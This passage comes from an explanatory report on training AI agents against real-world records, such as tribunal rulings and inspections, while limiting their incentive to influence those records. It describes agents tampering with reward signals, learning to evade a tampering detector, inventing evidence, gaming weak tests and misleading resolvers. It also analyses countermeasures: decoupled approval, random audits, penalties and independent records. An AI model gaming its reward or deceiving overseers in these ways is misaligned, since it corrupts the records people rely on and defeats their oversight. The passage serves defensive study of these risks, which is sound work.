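The question scores one point higher in both rows, so on average training favours it. In symbols, let $k$ be the action the overseer scores, $\delta(s,k)$ its true approval in state $s$, and $c$ the distortion caused by the action the agent took. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr]$$

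The distortion drops out because it is independent of $k$ and the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ is zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The agents received feedback through the distance between two blocks, which they could change by pushing the blocks.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
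|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, and decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The simulated overseer's approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was far better informed than a human adviser's would be.

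Decoupled approval assumes that a distortion affects all scores equally. That assumption fails if the agent persuades an adviser that one clinic's letters are unusually reliable, because only actions that use those letters will score higher, and training will favour them. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. A tribunal also can't provide decoupled approval, because it rules only on the submission it receives.

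### Keeping the agent away from the record and the resolver

An agent can't influence records that predate it, such as those Turtel and colleagues used to train their forecaster. They did not evaluate training on live feedback.

Old records can still reflect other people's influence on the recorder. If advisers won past appeals with exaggerated medical letters, an agent trained on their logged decisions will learn that exaggerated letters work. It may then mislead people later, even though it misled no one during training.

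The resolver needs protection too, because it is often a language model that the agent could persuade. Turtel and colleagues isolated theirs from the forecaster and argue that its mistakes are therefore only noise. They are right that the forecaster has no incentive to influence an isolated resolver, but random mistakes still change what the forecaster learns. If the resolver gets 10% of labels wrong in each direction, events with a true chance of 90% will receive a "yes" label 82% of the time, so a model trained with the log score will learn to forecast 82%.

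Isolating the resolver from the agent is harder in a live appeal because a written ruling may quote the agent's submission, which could contain wording that misleads the resolver. The developer can avoid this by giving the resolver only the outcome field from the tribunal's system. Isolating the resolver does not help if the agent has misled the tribunal itself.

A developer can also keep the record out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the agent. An agent trained against a check can learn to evade it, as happened in the experiment with apples. The tampering detector caught every case of tampering by a separate agent that had never trained against it. When the researchers used the detector as a penalty during training, the new agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest using such a detector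 to decide whether to deploy a system.

Trying many versions of an agent and keeping the best still creates some pressure to influence the tribunal, but much less than training does. Each ruling provides at most one bit of information, so training on 10,000 rulings could give the agent up to 10,000 bits about what the tribunal rewards, while choosing the best of fifty versions uses fewer than six bits. With selection alone, the agent learns almost nothing from its outcomes, good or bad, and it may still influence tribunals because of habits it learned elsewhere.

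### Holding back the reward

Holding back the reward until appeals end, as described earlier, means that an argument the higher court rejects earns nothing.

But holding back the reward until appeals are decided does little about wrongful wins that nobody challenges. Suppose inventing evidence raises an agent's win rate from 50% to 70%, and a higher court later overturns 5% of the extra wins. If each win earns a reward of 1, holding back the reward reduces the gain only from 0.20 to 0.19 per case. Even an agent that is certain to be found out on appeal does no worse than if it had lost honestly. To make inventing evidence lower the agent's expected reward, the developer has to detect it more often and penalize it.

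### How large an audit penalty must be

Suppose the developer audits a random share $a$ of cases, an audit detects invented evidence with probability $d$, and the agent loses $K$ each time. If inventing evidence gains the agent $G$ per case on average, the penalty outweighs the gain when

$$K > \frac{G}{a\,d}$$

If an invention gains the agent 0.20 and an audit catches 80% of the inventions in the cases it covers, auditing 5% of cases deters invention only if the penalty is above $0.20/(0.05 \times 0.8) = 5$, or five times the reward for a win.

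| Share of cases audited | Break-even penalty | Inventions per one caught | Variance the penalty adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 125 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 5 | 25 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.01 |

Unlike a contractor, who might go bankrupt before paying a fine of 25 times the fee, a model can be given a penalty of any size. But rare, large penalties make training noisy. For an agent that invents evidence in every case, the ordinary win-or-lose reward has a variance of 0.21, and the penalty adds more than twenty times that variance at a 1% audit rate. By luck, an agent could invent evidence hundreds of times without a penalty, and training would reinforce the habit in the meantime.

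*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested random audits in reinforcement learning, using a more trusted score to check and correct some of the rewards. Each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the trained model's win rate, as decided by a judge, by 3.9 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 6.5). The paper attributes part of the effect to the variance of the training signal. More audits also meant that the trusted score determined more of the rewards used in training, so deterrence may explain only some of the gain.

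Audits can help even when they cover only some accepted answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace digits according to rules, but could get a faulty checker to accept a wrong answer by copying a hint. Ordinary training raised the reward while lowering the share of correct answers. Auditing accepted answers reversed this, whether the audits covered 100%, 50% or 25% of them.

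The evidence on which cases to audit is mixed. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found random audits about as efficient as audits aimed at cases where two scores disagreed. As the model changed, the disagreements grew, and the targeted method audited 8.2% of attempts instead of the planned 5%. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) found a large advantage in auditing coding problems on which few of the model's attempts had passed a weak test, since a pass on a hard problem is more likely to be a cheat. Cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps. With randomly chosen problems, 36–52% of later attempts were still cheats.

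The developer of an appeals agent could apply this idea by auditing wins in cases that a forecaster had rated as weak. Some audits should stay random, because otherwise the agent could learn to cheat only in cases that look strong.

### Correcting a reward that training has already used

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* shows why replacing a wrong reward with the right one after a late audit or reversal may not be enough, even if the model has not yet trained on the wrong reward. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task, and one passes by cheating, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Correcting the cheat's reward to 0 makes all four equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Setting it to −1 removes the undeserved gain and deducts the same amount again as a penalty. Relative to the group's average, the cheat then gets a credit of −0.75 and each honest failure gets +0.25. In the coding tests,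 the correction to −1 eliminated cheating. With the correction to 0, targeted audits did no better than random ones.

The problem is worse once training has used the reward. A contractor who repays a bonus has the same amount of money as if it had never been paid, and the prospect of repayment may have discouraged cheating. With a model, the developer has already used the reward to change the weights, and setting the reward to zero in a database doesn't reverse that change.

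A later update with the opposite sign may not fully undo an earlier one. Suppose an agent uses a misleading argument with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and starts at 50%. Each time the argument earns a reward of 1, a policy-gradient update adds $1-\sigma(\theta)$ to $\theta$. After five such wins, the agent uses the argument 83% of the time. If a higher court then overturns all five and the developer applies five updates with a reward of −1, the probability falls only to 61%. The negative updates total less because they start when the agent already uses the argument often, which makes $1-\sigma(\theta)$ small.

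In this example, the developer could save the total change to $\theta$ and subtract it. In a language model, later training has built on the change, so subtracting it may damage other skills without removing the habit.

The habit may also have spread to other behavior. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models became clearly more misaligned on other tests once they learned to exploit flaws in their reward, while models that never learned to do this showed no such increase. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this wider misalignment, so that it appears only in some contexts. This risk strengthens the case for returning to an earlier copy of the model after a serious error, even if that loses months of training.

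### Using several independent records

Institutions can also reduce what an agent gains from influencing the recorder. The inspector in the earlier example passes 90% of safe kitchens and 10% of unsafe ones. If the agent is rewarded only when a laboratory test also passes the kitchen, and the test has the same error rates but makes its errors independently, a safe kitchen passes both checks 81% of the time and an unsafe one 1% of the time.

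Suppose half the kitchens are unsafe. With only the inspector's check, persuading the inspector to pass another 10% of the unsafe kitchens raises the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points. Adding the laboratory's check reduces that gain to 0.5 points, because the laboratory still fails most of the unsafe kitchens. Making another 10% of all kitchens safe still adds 8 points. However, 19% of safe kitchens now fail at least one check, up from 10%.

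These checks depend on the records being independent. If the laboratory tests samples that the agent chose, the agent could pass both checks with the same trick. A benefit payment that follows a tribunal's ruling is a second record, but it doesn't show that the ruling was right. A better check would be for a second panel to re-examine some claims using evidence it gathers itself, though that would cost much more than reading a payment database.

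### Comparing with cases the agent didn't handle

A comparison group can remove the agent's gain from making the inspector more lenient towards everyone. For example, the agent's reward could be the difference in pass rates between kitchens it advises, of which 50% are safe, and similar kitchens it doesn't advise, of which 40% are safe.

| Unsafe kitchens the inspector passes | Agent's kitchens that pass | Other kitchens that pass | Difference |
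|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 6 points |

General leniency now lowers a good agent's score by 2 points, because it hides part of the agent's advantage. An agent whose kitchens are worse than the others would still gain from general leniency, and any agent would gain from leniency that applied only to its own kitchens. An agent could also gain by making other kitchens look worse, for example by filing complaints about them.

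Counting every case assigned to the agent, as at Peterborough, removes the gain from turning away weak ones. Settlements should also count at their actual value to the client. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but it puts some people who want help into the comparison group. If the agent can't take everyone, a lottery for places creates that group without turning away anyone it could have helped.

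### Separating the recorder from people with an interest

An institution can limit private contact between its officials and anyone who gains from a particular result, hide from officials which cases an agent prepared, choose the official at random shortly before the decision, and keep outside parties from editing its database. If one inspector visits all 50 of an agent's kitchens, influencing that inspector affects 50 results, but if the institution picks one of 25 inspectors at random for each visit, influencing one affects two results on average.

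These rules protect against threats, favours and direct edits, but not against a misleading submission sent through the proper channel. They also reduce recorders' knowledge of what they assess. An inspector who visits the same kitchens for years may notice a gradual decline that a stranger would miss.

The developer also has to be kept separate from the scoring. It could publish its resolver, baseline and scoring date in advance and have an outside organisation compute the score, although an honest mistake would then be harder to fix.

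### Marking entries as provisional

The Institute for the Study of War introduced two notes after someone edited its map overnight in November 2025. The first appears while staff are updating the map and warns readers not to treat it as the day's assessment. The second replaces the first when the changes are final. A resolver can wait for the second note before using the map, which protects against unfinished legitimate edits and some manipulation.

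The notes alone might not have stopped that edit, because it happened outside working hours, when the map would normally be marked final. A resolver would be safer reading a copy saved when the institute declared the map final, then checking it against the next day's version before paying anyone. Courts could add a similar note to each ruling, stating whether the time for appeal has passed. Someone who can alter an entry may also be able to alter its note, so the institution needs a log of changes that that person can't edit.

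### The dispute over outcomes and approved steps

Silver and Sutton would object to relying on approved steps. They argue that an agent that learned to reason only from the human thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might explain physics through spirits, and one that learned from those of 300 years ago might explain it through Newton's mechanics. People got past each set of ideas by testing them against the world, which an agent that learns only from human approval can't do. As a modern example of learning through testing, they cite AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

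For appeals, the argument for training on rulings is that advisers may be wrong about what works, and rulings could correct their mistakes. If every adviser believes long submissions are better, an agent trained on their approval will write long ones, even if tribunals find short ones clearer.

Farquhar and colleagues' best reply is that when the reward is imperfect, people may be unable to tell whether a strange strategy that scores well is brilliant or exploits an error. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They could trust the result because the rules of Go define winning exactly. A tribunal's decision is a less reliable reward because a tribunal, unlike a proof checker, can accept a false claim if the submission is convincing enough.

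In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will have more in common with game-playing systems than with today's language models, but disputes that Silver and Sutton already know roughly how to make such AI care about people.

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of both positions. Liang and colleagues' success with simulated hindsight supports training on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues respond that hindsight fixes flattery in a single answer but can encourage tricks spread over several steps. Their loan agent is an example, though Liang and colleagues' method deliberately keeps the simulated outcome independent of what the chatbot said. In the simulated produce business described earlier, rewarding single orders raised the reward but lowered the profit, which counts against approving steps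 without considering how they fit together.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates models that score final outcomes as the most resistant to gaming, because they depend on checking answers against the truth. It describes scores for individual steps as noisier, and notes that a model can exploit them with long but empty reasoning. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that researchers generally consider gaming inevitable when training relies only on a learned scorer of steps. Much of this work concerns problems such as mathematics, where the final answer is hard to manipulate. It shows that step scorers can be gamed, but provides little evidence on whether a tribunal's ruling is harder to game.

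*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that rewarding steps does no harm exactly when the actions that earn the most step reward also lead to the best outcome. An official record used as a reward has to meet the same condition. A developer should therefore ask whether advisers or rulings favor the wrong action more often, and how much the agent can increase those errors.

Outcomes are the better reward for an agent that only forecasts, because it can't affect the record. For an agent that writes to the tribunal, rewarding steps that advisers approve is safer if the advisers are competent and have time to read what they approve. Rulings in cases that people handled without the agent can correct some of the advisers' mistaken beliefs. If the advisers also learn from the agent's cases, its influence on the tribunal can gradually shape what they approve. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches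 on an agent whose work leads to a real official record.

### What each measure blocks and costs

| Measure | Route of influence it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Plans that mislead or pressure the recorder over several steps | Expert time, and good strategies the overseer doesn't recognise |
| Decoupled approval | Making an overseer more generous in general | The overseer must judge actions that nobody took |
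| Records older than the agent | Any influence by the agent on the record | No practice on its own cases |
| Isolated resolver | Persuading or altering the resolver | Less context for ambiguous records |
| Record used only for evaluation | Most of the training pressure behind every route | The agent learns almost nothing from outcomes |
| Reward held until appeals end | False evidence and bad arguments that a higher court rejects | Longer delay |
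| Later correction | The same, when discovered after training | Lost training, and habits that may remain |
| Random audits with penalties | Falsification and pressure that an auditor can detect | Auditors' time and noisier training |
| Several independent records | Reclassification, or influence on one recorder | More checks, and more good outcomes that fail one |
| Comparison group with every case counted | Choosing easy cases, hiding losses in settlements, and general leniency | Some people go without the agent's help |
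| Separate recorder | Threats, favours and direct edits | Less local knowledge |
| Provisional entries | Brief false edits and early scoring | Waiting for the final entry |
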